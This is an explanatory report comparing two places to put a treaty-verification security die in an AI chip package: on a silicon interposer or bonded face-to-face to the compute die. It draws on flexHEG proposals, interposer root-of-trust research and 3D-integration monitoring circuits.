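# Where to put a security die in an AI chip package for treaty verification: on an interposer or bonded to the compute die

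## What a treaty asks of a security die, and the two places it can go

A security die is a small, separately made chip that shares a package with an AI chip, monitors what the AI chip does and signs reports about it. AI governance researchers have proposed such hardware so that states could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement, such as a cap on the computation used to train one model. The AI chip, or compute die, comes from a commercial designer who keeps its plans secret, whereas the security die would have an open design that both sides had examined beforehand.

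Engineers could set the security die next to the compute die on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries several dies side by side and the wires between them. Or they could bond it face-to-face onto the compute die, so that the wiring of the two chips meets. No published study appears to compare the two options for treaty use. A comparison has to draw on treaty proposals, hardware-security research and packaging data that mostly address other problems, so much of it is inference.

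### Why rival states might want one

Suppose two states agree to limit their use of AI chips. Neither trusts the other, and at least one distrusts the company that designed the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that the ideal solution would be an inspector who sees everything and passes on only a verdict, but they think it extremely difficult to find one whom all the major powers would trust. Opening the data centres to the rival's own experts is hardly better, since it would expose military secrets and hand over the technology that the states are competing in. Petrie and colleagues instead propose that a jointly examined device do the inspector's job.

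*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sorts the hardware options by where the monitoring happens. Security features inside the AI chip can observe its work most fully, but then the same chip runs the workload and reports on it. A state that distrusts the chip's designer has little reason to believe those reports. Engineers also usually cannot repair a flaw in finished silicon, so a fix could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices outside the chip avoid relying on the chip to report on itself, but they must infer its behaviour from external measurements, which leaves more room for cheating.

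A security die in the package falls somewhere between these two approaches. It is a separate piece of silicon with its own design, and it could be made in a different factory, but it sits within millimetres or even micrometres of the computation. Its position in the package largely determines how far it keeps the advantages of both approaches.

### The flexHEG design

The idea of a security die grew out of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a concept proposed by David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In July 2024, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out the aim of building hardware that would make it technically impossible for any state to break the rules alone, with convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A month later, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the concept into a design in *Mechanisms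 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA then commissioned a longer, three-part study, which was published in April 2025. By then a prototype existed, though it monitored little more than power draw. The design relies on a guarantee processor, an interlock and a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with an open design. It observes the AI chip, applies the agreed rules and signs its findings with a secret key. To check a cap on training computation, for example, each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and sends the count as a signed receipt when that result moves to another chip. Adding up the receipts back to the randomly initialised model gives the total. The processor can then report only that the total fell below the cap, which keeps the developer's methods private.

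With an interlock, all data and instructions bound for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) identifies the main advantage as letting the verifying state treat the AI chip as a black box. Nobody has to understand or trust the chip's internals if nothing can enter or leave unobserved. An interlock can also hold traffic back, so it can enforce a rule as well as report on it. However, it has to keep pace with the AI chip, so a faster chip may require a redesign, whereas a device that only monitors traffic can stay unchanged for longer.

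The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and protects them from tampering. One type has a fine conductive mesh in its walls and constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which a drill hole would change. A tamper-evident enclosure preserves traces of tampering for inspectors to find. A tamper-responsive one immediately erases the secret keys when it detects tampering, and it may also destroy the AI chip, for instance by setting thousands of one-time switches scattered through its circuits. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for an agreement that requires only verification. A security die inside the package would still need some enclosure, though perhaps a less demanding one.

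In the 2024 design the interlock was a component in its own right. Petrie and Aarne instead count only the processor and the enclosure as main components, and treat the interlock as one way of supplying the processor with data. They list four possible forms for it: a block of circuitry inside the AI chip, a chiplet near the AI chip, a part of the memory, or a separate relay on the network. A chiplet is a small die meant to share a package with others, and "near" could mean either on an interposer or bonded to the compute die.

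*Guaranteeable Memory*, a paper by Petrie for a workshop on technical AI governance, proposes a more specific version for memory, an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the stacks of fast memory in an AI package. The chiplet would read memory traffic directly, without relying on the compute die to report it accurately, and Petrie expects the geometry of the stack itself to make tampering hard. The argument about tampering partly applies to a security die bonded to the compute die, since any stack hides the surfaces where its dies meet. However, a chiplet under the memory could read only the data that the compute die fetches and stores, not data that stays inside it.

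Petrie and colleagues, in the 2024 design, give three reasons for putting the guarantee processor on a separate die rather than on the AI chip: outsiders can audit a separate chip more easily, it requires less change to the AI chip's design, and it can serve several kinds of AI chip. They also name a serious drawback: somebody could intercept AI chips before the security chip is attached and run them without any limits. Pairing the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip will not work without its particular partner, would help. But circuitry in the AI chip would have to enforce the pairing, and the verifying state has not audited that chip's design. Both placements in the package carry the risk of interception until assembly.

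Both placements would also take years to matter, because nobody can add a die to a finished package, so either one requires new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in hardware of this kind would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on it. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034.

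### The adversary

Commercial chip security mostly protects a chip's owner from outsiders, but a treaty's security die must guard against cheating by the owner, the host state whose chips it monitors. The host state keeps the chips in its own buildings, supplies their power and cooling, and employs the people who service them.

Petrie and Aarne describe such a state as a covert adversary. It will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but it wants to remain in good standing, because a state willing to break the rules openly would have no use for verification. They think a covert operation could involve hundreds of people with specialised skills. The host state may also have helped design or make the security hardware, giving it the chance to plant a weakness years in advance that can look like an ordinary engineering choice. Petrie and Aarne give the examples of an enclosure that is vulnerable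 to one particular kind of laser attack, and an interlock with stray electrical coupling that an attacker can exploit under the right conditions.

The risk of discovery restrains the host state. Foreign intelligence services, random inspections or a seal that shows signs of opening could expose its tampering, and the risk grows with the number of chips it alters. How many it needs to alter depends on the rule it wants to break. Baker and colleagues focus on AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. To hide a training run of that size, the host state would have to defeat thousands of security dies. It might need to defeat only one to steal a model that the hardware is supposed to keep locked in. An attack that takes a skilled team a month per package is therefore a minor threat to a cap on computation but a serious threat to a rule about where a model may go.

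Some agreements would go further and have the hardware block forbidden work. For these, Petrie and Aarne also consider an overt adversary, a state that openly breaks its commitments and assigns thousands of experts to defeating the block. Evidence of tampering would not deter such a state. The hardware has to resist the attack, or at least make unlocking each chip so slow and expensive that unlocking the whole fleet is not worthwhile.

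The host state also has reason for suspicion, because it is letting a device that its rival helped design into its most valuable computers. The device might leak secrets or sabotage the chips, either by shutting them down suddenly or by causing small errors that nobody can trace, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the parties could design the security processor together and justify every choice to each other. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors gave different results. This would require room in the package for two security dies.

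### What is inside a chip package

A die is a thin rectangle of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Its transistors lie in a very shallow layer at one surface. The factory builds many layers of copper wiring on top of them, ending in metal pads, and this side is called the face. The rest of the thickness is plain silicon that serves mainly as support, and the opposite surface, called the back, is bare. In most high-performance packages, the die lies face down. Power and signals enter through the face, and heat leaves through the back.

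A microbump is a small solder joint that connects a pad on one die to a pad on an interposer or another die. The pitch, which is the distance between the centres of neighbouring joints, is usually tens of micrometres. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without solder. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces, each with copper pads set in an insulator, until they are almost perfectly flat, then presses them together. The insulators stick to each other, and heat then makes the copper expand until facing pads fuse. The pads can be much closer together than microbumps, and the dies are very hard to separate without wrecking both.

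An interposer works like a miniature circuit board made of silicon, with far finer wires than an ordinary board can hold. A passive interposer contains only wires, while an active one also has transistors and can do some processing. The interposer lies between the dies and everything below them, so power and signals pass through it in vertical conductors called through-silicon vias (TSVs).

AI chips already depend on these techniques for their memory. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks several memory dies on a base die, whose fine microbumps connect the stack to a processor in the same package through a silicon interposer or a smaller silicon bridge. Engineers call placing dies side by side 2.5D packaging and stacking them 3D packaging. AMD (2024) reports using both in its Instinct MI300X, an AI accelerator released in 2023. Neither placement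 of a security die therefore requires a new kind of packaging, although bonding someone else's die to its most valuable processor is a further step for a manufacturer.

In a face-to-face stack, the wiring sides of the two dies touch, so a signal can cross directly from one die's wiring to the other's. In a face-to-back stack, the wiring side of one die rests on the bare silicon of the other, and signals need TSVs to pass through that silicon.

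### The two placements in cross-section

When the security die is on the interposer, the cooler sits above all the dies. It is either a metal heat sink with fans or a liquid-cooled plate, and it presses on the backs of the dies through a layer of heat-conducting material and often a metal lid. The compute die, memory stacks and security die sit side by side beneath it, with the dies face down and microbumps connecting them to the interposer. Fine wires near the interposer's upper surface run between the dies, while TSVs carry power and outside signals through its body. Larger solder bumps connect the interposer to the package substrate, a laminated board that spreads the connections out. The server's circuit board is at the bottom.

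A tap is a connection that copies a signal from inside the compute die to the security die. In this layout, the copied signal has to travel through the compute die's wiring to a pad, down a microbump, along the interposer and up another microbump.

The interposer stays in place when the security die is bonded to the compute die, because the memory still needs it. Face-to-face bonding allows the two dies above it to be stacked in either order. If the security die goes underneath, the layers from the cooler down are the compute die's back, transistors and wiring, the bond, the security die's wiring, transistors and back, and then the interposer. The compute die keeps its direct contact with the cooler, but its face, where power and data enter, rests against the security die. The manufacturer must therefore bring these connections up through TSVs in the security die or, if that die is small,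 around its edges.

If the security die goes on top, the compute die has to lie face up. Power and data then reach the compute die through TSVs in its own silicon, which its designer must plan for, and its heat has to pass through the security die to reach the cooler. Whichever die is on top, a tap only has to cross the bond, a distance of micrometres.

### Five criteria, and who cares about them

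Petrie and Aarne give 25 design goals for a flexHEG system. Placement inside the package bears most directly on five properties.

Monitoring coverage is the share of the compute die's relevant activity that the security die can observe. What counts as relevant depends on the agreement. A cap on total computation requires observing less than a rule about training data does. In the 2024 design, the security die would ideally observe instructions, incoming and outgoing data, snapshots of memory and usage figures. The design includes the caveat that the data the AI chip reports may not deserve full trust if the chip's design is secret or too complicated to check. A tap deep inside the compute die could reveal a great deal, but an unaudited designer decides what the tap connects to.

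Bypass resistance is how hard it is to use the compute die while the security die is cut off, avoided or fed false signals. Given the adversary described above, the sensible measure is the cost and the risk of detection for each chip the host state subverts.

Inspectability is how well an outside party can check the security die and its connections in the finished package. In practice, this mostly means testing and imaging a random sample. The verifying state wants to confirm that the die is genuine and that its taps connect where they should, while the host state wants to confirm that the die contains nothing extra.

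Separability is the extent to which the security die can have its own design, factory, tests and replacement schedule, independent of the compute die. This matters a good deal politically because rival states might agree to supervise a production line for one small, simple chip, but are much less likely to agree to this for the world's most advanced processors.

The thermal penalty is the extra heat the compute die has to bear because of the security die, or the performance it gives up to stay cool. The security die's own power use may be significant. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Such a chip can give off up to 1,200 watts, so an equally efficient security die would need about 6 watts, and one made in an older factory would need more.

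An ordinary chip buyer would rank these properties differently from a treaty party. The buyer has no wish to defeat its own chip's security, so bypass resistance matters to it mainly as protection against intruders. Wide monitoring coverage may look like a liability, because it adds a component that could leak the buyer's data. The buyer cares more about added heat, which reduces the speed it is paying for. Aarne and Petrie note that buyers are poorly equipped to judge a chip's security and that designers in a hurry cut corners in testing it. A hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. A packaging method's popularity among chip makers is therefore weak evidence that it suits a treaty.

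A treaty party can tolerate some inefficiency, but not a die whose reports it has no grounds to believe. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with high-level political support. The two sides of an agreement would rank the criteria differently. The verifying state cares most about coverage and bypass resistance. The host state cares about inspectability and heat, and it wants the die to have access to no more information than the agreement requires. In a reciprocal treaty each state has both roles, so it must accept in its own data centres whatever placement it demands in its rival's.

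## The case for a security die on the interposer

To do much, a compute die must fetch data from memory, exchange results with other chips and take instructions from the server. In a package with an interposer, nearly all of those signals pass through the interposer, which can come from a different company than the compute die. If the parties trust the interposer and the security die attached to it, they can monitor the compute die's traffic without trusting anything inside the compute die.

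### Keeping trusted and untrusted silicon apart

Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi and their collaborators have worked on this idea since 2019, though for a different purpose. Their work is meant for buyers, such as government agencies, that want the speed of commercial chips but fear that someone has hidden malicious circuits, known as hardware Trojans, in them. The factories these buyers trust usually cannot make the most advanced chips. Security features inside the commercial chip are little help, because whoever planted a Trojan could have disabled them too.

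*An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) proposed putting the security circuits into the interposer and making it the only route between chiplets. Engineers call such a component a root of trust, because the rest of the system relies on it for security while its own security does not depend on the chiplets. A chiplet cannot read, alter or divert a message between two others, because the wires carrying the message never reach it. If a chiplet sends a forbidden request, the interposer blocks it. The system may lose some data or stop working for a while, but it stays secure. The interposer is also simple enough to make with an old manufacturing process, which a trusted factory is more likely to have.

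Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) turned the proposal into a detailed design in *2.5D Root of Trust*. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) survey the group's work in a paper with the same main title.

A verifying state, much like the wary buyer, would rather trust a small amount of simple hardware than a large amount of complicated hardware. The interposer also avoids a weakness that the 2019 and 2020 papers note. Monitors stacked on a processor depend on taps inside the untrusted chip and could receive false data from them.

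Nabeel and colleagues assume that trusted people assemble and run the machine, and they do not consider physical attacks by its users. That assumption does not carry over to a treaty, where the main adversary is the user. Their work therefore provides evidence about what an untrusted compute die can do to a trusted interposer, but very little about what an owner with a well-equipped laboratory could do.

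### Three ways to connect the security die

The value of putting the security die on the interposer depends on the wiring. The simplest arrangement puts it at the end of a side link on a passive interposer, where it exchanges messages with the other dies but their messages to each other do not pass through it. Much of the industry's thinking follows this pattern. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, a blog post promoting products from the chip-security company Rambus, describes a "Main Security Chiplet" that determines which other chiplets can be trusted. Every other chiplet contains a smaller security block that proves the chiplet's identity, checks its software and encrypts its links.

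That could work well among cooperating suppliers. In a treaty, however, the verifying state would distrust the compute die's designer, who would also have designed the block inside it.

Williams and colleagues make two objections to a root of trust built as a chiplet. First, if the factory is untrustworthy, the security chiplet may be compromised. Second, even an uncompromised security chiplet receives only what the network between the dies passes to it, so a malicious chiplet can act where the security chiplet can't monitor it, or a Trojan in the network can route messages around the security chiplet. A treaty could address the first objection by having both sides supervise the security die's production. The second is harder to answer, because even a perfectly made die at the end of a side link depends on other parts for information about what is happening.

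*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) adds that a central security component can become a single point of failure. It proposes spreading chiplet authentication over several dies, using a cryptographic method that lets the dies compute a joint answer without revealing their inputs. This would help to detect a counterfeit or substituted die, but it would not show what a genuine compute die was doing.

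A second arrangement keeps the passive interposer but routes the traffic through the security die, which acts as a gateway. Nabeel and colleagues mention this option in a footnote to the 2019 paper. It answers the objection about visibility, since the interposer provides no other path between the dies. It also closely resembles the flexHEG interlock. The verifying state would have to check the interposer's wiring as well as the security die, because one undeclared wire between the compute die and its memory would defeat the scheme.

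The gateway's weakness is bandwidth. In the 2020 paper, Nabeel and colleagues reject it because all traffic would have to pass through one or a few security chiplets, and because having to manufacture two trusted components could make the design uneconomical. The expense matters less to states that already expect to pay for verification, but the bottleneck matters more because AI chips move far more data than the processors in the study.

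These researchers favour the remaining arrangement, which builds the security logic into an active interposer. Each connection or memory gets its own monitor, so no central die has to handle everything, and the network between the dies becomes part of the trusted hardware. This addresses both the limited view and the possibility of a Trojan in the network. It still requires a trustworthy factory, now to make the interposer.

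However, an active interposer changes what the parties have to agree on. A small security die could be a standard part that fits many AI chips, whereas an interposer is specific to one package, and its maker needs to know the size, position and connections of every die on it. A mixed design might be more practical. In the 2019 version, the unit that loads the security rules could be a trusted processor mounted on the interposer. By extension, the parties to a treaty could put the keys, the rules and the reporting software in a standard security die and leave only simple monitors in the interposer. Nobody appears to have worked out this design for a treaty.

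### What happens to one memory request

The 2020 design shows how such a monitor works. It has 64 small processor cores on four chiplets, which share four memory chiplets through a bus in the interposer. A transaction monitor guards each memory. In one simulation, the cores divide up a mathematical task and store their intermediate results in the shared memory. Core 2 tries to overwrite one of core 1's results.

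A request from core 2 leaves its chiplet through a microbump and enters an interface in the interposer. The interface attaches the core's identity number, which is fixed in the interposer's circuits, so core 2 cannot send requests under core 1's number. The bus then carries the request to the monitor in front of the requested memory.

The monitor first checks the address against a list of policies. Each policy specifies a core, a range of addresses and permission to read, write or both. It defines the range with an address and a mask, which marks some of the address's binary digits as free to vary. Setting those digits to 0 gives the bottom of the range, and setting them to 1 gives the top. This format lets the monitor test an address with a few logic gates. Core 2 has permission to use the addresses on either side of core 1's result, but no policy covers the result itself.

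Some requests would pass this check and still do harm, such as a write that copies a secret encryption key into memory that other cores can read. A second check therefore compares the data being written with a list of values that a particular core may not store in a particular place. The second check adds one clock cycle to the writes it applies to.

Any request that matches no policy fails by default. A filter drops core 2's request before it reaches the memory, core 2 receives a generic error message, and a trusted control processor in the interposer receives an alert. The address check takes the same time whether it allows or refuses a request. This and the generic error message keep an attacker from working out which addresses are protected and which are unused.

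The rules in the 2020 design control which core may use which piece of memory. A treaty monitor would need different rules, because a cap on training computation limits how much work the chip does. A monitor in the same position could perhaps count the data passing through it, or copy a random sample for the security die to examine, but the 2020 design does neither. The parties would also have to decide who may change the rules, because the machine's trusted operator loads them in that design, and under a treaty the operator is the party being monitored.

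### Checking the messages between caches

Permission checks miss some attacks because the messages involved are valid. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If several processors share a main memory, one may change a value that another has copied. A cache-coherence protocol has the processors exchange messages that cancel outdated copies. The protocol works below the operating system and does not check which program may see which data.

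*Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called GETXspy that exploits this. A spy program on one chiplet writes to chosen addresses. Each write causes a memory controller to broadcast a cancellation to every core, and a Trojan on another chiplet reads the pattern of addresses as ones and zeros. In simulation, the attack leaked 4.22 megabits per second even though the spy and the Trojan shared no memory. Nabeel's transaction monitors would not have stopped it, because no request broke an access rule.

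Chacon and colleagues' remedy is a coherence message checker, which comes in two versions. One, CMC-1, guards each point where a chiplet's messages enter the interposer. It checks the sender's identity, the message type and whether the chiplet may use the region of memory the message addresses. If a check fails, the whole system halts.

The other version, CMC-2, guards the memory controllers. Before a broadcast goes out, it looks up which chiplets have access to the memory region involved. It sends the message only to those chiplets and replies to the sender on behalf of the rest, so the Trojan in the GETXspy attack receives nothing to decode. Skipping the other chiplets is safe because a chiplet without access to a region cannot hold a copy of anything in it.

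The checkers need little storage. Each chiplet's rights over each region take two bits, so a table for 8 chiplets and 64 regions takes 1,024 bits. Twelve copies, one for each guarded connection, take 1.5 kilobytes. Two states could easily inspect and agree on a table that small. It would be harder for them to agree to let a checker halt the machine after a violation, because a host state would worry that its rival could trigger a halt on purpose. If an agreement requires only verification, the checker could record the violation and let the work continue.

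### What the researchers measured

Williams and colleagues list the overheads of this approach together, but the figures come from separate studies of 64-core systems. The speed figure comes from Chacon and colleagues, who simulated eight chiplets, each with eight cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The chiplets ran at 1 gigahertz. The interposer, which they assumed would come from an older factory, ran at 250 megahertz. Selected programs from SPEC 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks, ran about 4 percent slower on average with the checkers on.

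Slowdowns varied widely around that average. Several programs barely slowed down, while one called *sphinx3* lost about 27 percent of its performance. Because 68 percent of its second-level cache lookups missed, many more of its requests had to cross the interposer and wait for a check. Adding more queues to the network reduced the average loss to about 2 percent. When two programs ran together on separate chiplets, the results ranged from 5 percent slower to 6 percent faster. The speedups occurred because CMC-2 removed broadcasts that would have clogged the network. The journal version by Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2024), *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-based Chiplet Systems*, also reports that the overhead shrinks as systems and their memories grow.

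*Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares two layouts of a 64-core RISC-V system, one on a passive interposer without security features and one on an active interposer with them. The secured version covered 18.5 percent less area, and its interposer used 3.2 percent less power. Logic filled only 2.68 percent of the active interposer.

The savings in area and power came from changes other than the security features. The area shrank because Park and colleagues moved the network and the voltage regulators from separate chiplets into the interposer. The power fell because an active interposer can boost signals along the way, so long wires take less power to drive. The security features alone raised the system's power use by 1.17 percent. In Park and colleagues' breakdown, the 3.2 percent saving applies only to the interposer, whose power fell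 from 172.8 to 167.2 milliwatts, although Williams and colleagues describe it as a saving in total system power. The current drawn by the whole system fell from 9.69 to 9.61 amperes, or less than 1 percent. An AI package with no separate network or regulator chiplets to move into the interposer would still have the overhead of the security features but miss much of the saving.

In the 2020 design by Nabeel and colleagues, adding the security features raised power use by about 13 percent compared with an otherwise identical version that also had an active interposer. The monitors were a large part of the system because the cores were tiny. The researchers expect the overhead to matter less with bigger processors, and the 1.17 percent in Park's design fits that expectation.

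The low utilisation matters for manufacturing because a speck of dust that ruins a transistor often does no harm to a coarse wire. An interposer full of transistors is therefore much more likely to fail than a passive one, which has none. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces calculations of how many interposers would be usable at various defect rates. At the highest rate considered, 94.1 percent of passive interposers are usable, compared with 92.4 percent if a tenth of the area is active and 61.5 percent if all of it is. At 2.68 percent utilisation, the monitors should waste very little silicon. The waste could be greater on the much bigger interposers that AI chips use, since a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect.

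None of these secured systems exists as a physical chip. Nabeel's and Park's teams produced detailed layouts with commercial design software and simulated the security circuits, although Park's team tested only one security interface, without the rest of the network. Chacon's team simulated the system's behaviour at a higher level. All three teams left others to write the software that would manage the rules. The closest existing chip is a 96-core processor, described by Park's team, that the French research institute CEA-Leti built with STMicroelectronics. Its six chiplets sit on an active interposer that contains network links and voltage regulators. The processor shows that engineers can build such an interposer, but this one has no security role.

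### From shared memory to AI chips

The systems in these studies have many processors that share memory through a common network. In a typical AI package, by contrast, each stack of high-bandwidth memory has its own dense bundle of wires to the compute die. These wires run straight across the interposer, so there is no network where a monitor could sit.

The researchers recognise this limit. Chacon and colleagues say their chiplets could contain graphics processors or other accelerators, provided they share memory and follow a coherence protocol. Nabeel and colleagues would monitor an accelerator's use of shared memory but not its use of built-in memory. Even in Park's system, each group of cores has a direct link to its own cache that bypasses the monitors, and most traffic never enters the monitored network. If an AI package kept its private memory links, the monitors would miss its busiest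 connections.

Putting monitors on those links would be a far bigger job. In Chacon's main simulation, a 64-bit link into the interposer network runs at 250 megahertz and carries up to 2 gigabytes per second. One stack of HBM4 memory can deliver around 2 terabytes per second, a thousand times as much, and an AI package holds several stacks. Approving every request at that rate would be hard for logic made in an old, trusted factory.

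We can therefore infer little about AI chips from the 4 percent slowdown. The 27 percent loss may overstate the effect on them, even though AI work also depends heavily on memory outside the compute die. AI chips run thousands of operations at once and can often do something else while they wait for data, so a short delay may slow them less than it slows an ordinary processor. A shortage of bandwidth would slow them more than a short delay would. Only a simulation of an AI chip with monitored memory links could determine the slowdown, and the published studies do not include one. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) calls the security of AI systems built from several vendors' chiplets a critical gap that research has yet to address.

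A treaty can require less than these designs provide. Their monitors hold back each request until it passes a check, but a monitor that only has to report could let everything through at full speed while copying a small sample of the traffic or counting how much data moves. It could also ignore memory traffic and monitor the links that leave the package, which carry less data and are where the flexHEG design would issue receipts for intermediate results. Nabeel and colleagues also suggest adding sensors to an active interposer to track the power each chiplet draws. Because the compute die gets its power through the interposer, these sensors could give a rough measure of the die's activity without relying on any data from it.

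AI traffic may also be easier to interpret than ordinary traffic. Knechtel and colleagues point out that running a large language model moves huge amounts of data in highly predictable patterns. They warn that a malicious chiplet could use these patterns to reconstruct the model's architecture, or could steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A treaty monitor might use the same patterns to tell training from other work. The host state would then need to be sure that the monitor could not also learn the model's secrets.

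### Room on the interposer

Space is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Manufacturers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in April 2026 that it was producing packages of 5.5 reticles, or roughly 4,700 square millimetres. It plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 that would hold about ten large compute dies and twenty stacks of memory, and still larger versions for 2029. A security die of 50 square millimetres, an illustrative size, would occupy about 1 percent of the package now in production. The interposer could also hold two security dies side by side if each bloc insisted on supplying its own.

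Memory stacks and neighbouring compute dies take up the space along the compute die's edges, because fast connections need short wires. A security die on a side link needs little bandwidth, so it can sit in a corner of the interposer. A gateway die would have to sit between the compute die and the parts it communicates with, and would need broad connections on both sides. Engineers would probably have to plan the whole package around it.

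An active interposer avoids this problem because its monitors lie underneath the dies. It also may not need transistors across thousands of square millimetres. Nabeel and colleagues note that a designer can confine the logic to a small area and make only that part as an active chip, much like the small silicon bridges Intel uses to join neighbouring dies.

The case for the interposer should be stronger for packages with more compute dies. In a package with ten compute dies, bonding a security die to each would mean ten security dies and ten bonds to inspect. One security die on the interposer could collect reports from monitors under all ten compute dies and observe the traffic between those dies.

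## The case for a security die bonded to the compute die

Monitors in an interposer can observe only what leaves the compute die, and much of the die's activity stays inside it. The die carries out instructions and passes numbers between its circuits, and it sends no request to memory when it finds data in one of its caches. A security die bonded to the compute die can connect directly to the wires that carry these internal signals. It can also change the signals, which would be useful if an agreement required the hardware to block forbidden work.

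Between 2006 and 2013, researchers at the University of California and the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, worked out how such a connection could function. In *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration*, Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues (2010) call the added die the control plane and the ordinary processor the computation plane. For treaty verification, these would be the security die and the compute die.

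### One processor for two kinds of buyer

The researchers wanted to solve an economic problem. A few buyers, such as the armed forces, need unusually strong security hardware, but most do not want to pay for it. A manufacturer that put it in every processor would lose sales to a cheaper competitor. Making a separate secure processor for those few buyers is no better, because small production runs cost so much per chip that designers often settle for an outdated manufacturing process.

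Valamehr and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer make one processor with spare connection points. Most buyers would get the processor alone, and a few would get it with a security die bonded on top, made in a factory those buyers trust. A companion paper by Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration*, notes that the security die could use a much older and cheaper process than the processor and go through a stricter design review.

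An AI company could likewise sell the same compute die to customers inside and outside an agreement. The idea of an optional die goes back to *Introspective 3D Chips*, a 2006 paper in which Mysore, Agrawal and colleagues proposed it to help programmers find bugs. They estimated that the United States had 225 million personal computers but only 700,000 programmers, so about one computer in 300 would need the extra die. A treaty, by contrast, might cover most high-end AI chips. The parties would then have little reason to keep the security die optional, and they could demand compute dies that do not work without one.

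### Five ways to connect to a signal

Because the security die cannot cut a wire in the compute die, the compute die's designer has to put small electronic switches in the wires that matter and let the security die control them. The control signals travel through vertical connections between the dies, which the researchers call posts. Chips already use similar switches to turn off idle circuits. Huffmire and colleagues describe five basic circuits.

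Tapping copies a signal to the security die while the original continues to its destination. It takes two posts, one to carry the copy and another to turn the tap on.

Disabling stops a signal by opening a switch in its wire, which requires one post. A security die could use disabling to cut one processor core off from a shared link while another core is using the link.

Rerouting combines tapping with disabling, so the signal goes to the security die and nowhere else. It takes three posts.

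Inserting sends a signal from the security die into a circuit on the compute die. It takes two posts, one for the signal and one to connect it to the circuit.

Overriding disables the original signal and inserts a new one in its place, which takes three posts.

A designer can combine these circuits to send an internal signal through the security die and back. *A 3D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues, 2012) describes a small processor whose data passes through an encryption unit on the second die before reaching memory. Under a treaty, the same arrangement could perhaps keep a model's weights from leaving the compute die in readable form.

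Processors that ship without a security die must still work normally. An unconnected post would leave its switch in an unpredictable state. The designer therefore adds a resistor that ties the switch to the supply voltage, which keeps the signal flowing until a security die takes control. Taps do not need this resistor, because a tap that stays off does not affect the original signal.

A verifying state would want the opposite default, with essential signals blocked until the security die turns them on. In principle, that is a small change to the circuit. But as with cryptographic pairing, the state would be relying on an unaudited design to enforce that default.

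The host state, which fears untraceable sabotage, would worry more about inserting and overriding. An agreement that requires only verification could restrict the security die to taps. Taps still need careful design. In an early version of one circuit in the 2012 report, somebody who controlled the posts could have driven a signal backwards through the tap and caused a short circuit. Valamehr and colleagues corrected this in a later version and also propose one-way circuits that let signals pass only from the compute die to the security die. These circuits can sit in the compute die, so a host state whose own companies design its chips could add them itself.

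The 2012 report also describes a general-purpose connection point with four posts, which a security die can use to tap, disable, reroute or override a signal. Adding 128 of them would increase the area of a very simple processor by about 4.5 percent, and that of a large chip by a smaller percentage. The researchers consider it infeasible to put one on every signal, so they recommend putting them on registers (the small stores that hold the numbers in use), control signals and shared links. For a treaty, somebody would have to choose these points years before the chips went into service, and a poor choice could not be corrected later.

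### A monitor for the cache

The researchers' most detailed example is protecting an encryption program from a spy program on the same processor. The spy program fills a shared cache with its data. When the encryption program runs, it pushes some of that data out. The spy program then reads its data again and times each read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the encryption program used. Those parts depend on the secret key, so the spy program can gradually work out the key.

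The defence lets the encryption program lock its data into the cache. For each cache line (a small block of the cache), the security die stores the ID number of the program that owns it and whether that program has locked it. Two special instructions, secure load and secure store, let a program change these records.

Suppose the spy requests data that would replace a locked line. A tap copies the requested address to the security die, and other posts supply the spy's program number. The monitor looks up the line and finds that a different program has locked it. It then overrides the cache's write-enable signal, which normally allows new data into the cache. The spy still gets its data from main memory, but the locked line stays in the cache. If the line were unlocked, or belonged to the spy, the monitor would allow the replacement.

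On the small ARM processor that Valamehr and colleagues use as an example, the monitor would need fewer than 100 posts, which would take up about as much silicon as 50 bits of memory.

An interposer monitor could not do this job, because the decision concerns a signal that never leaves the compute die. A treaty monitor would tap different signals. For example, to measure how much computation a chip performs, it might record the start of each matrix multiplication and the size of the matrices, which could require relatively few posts.

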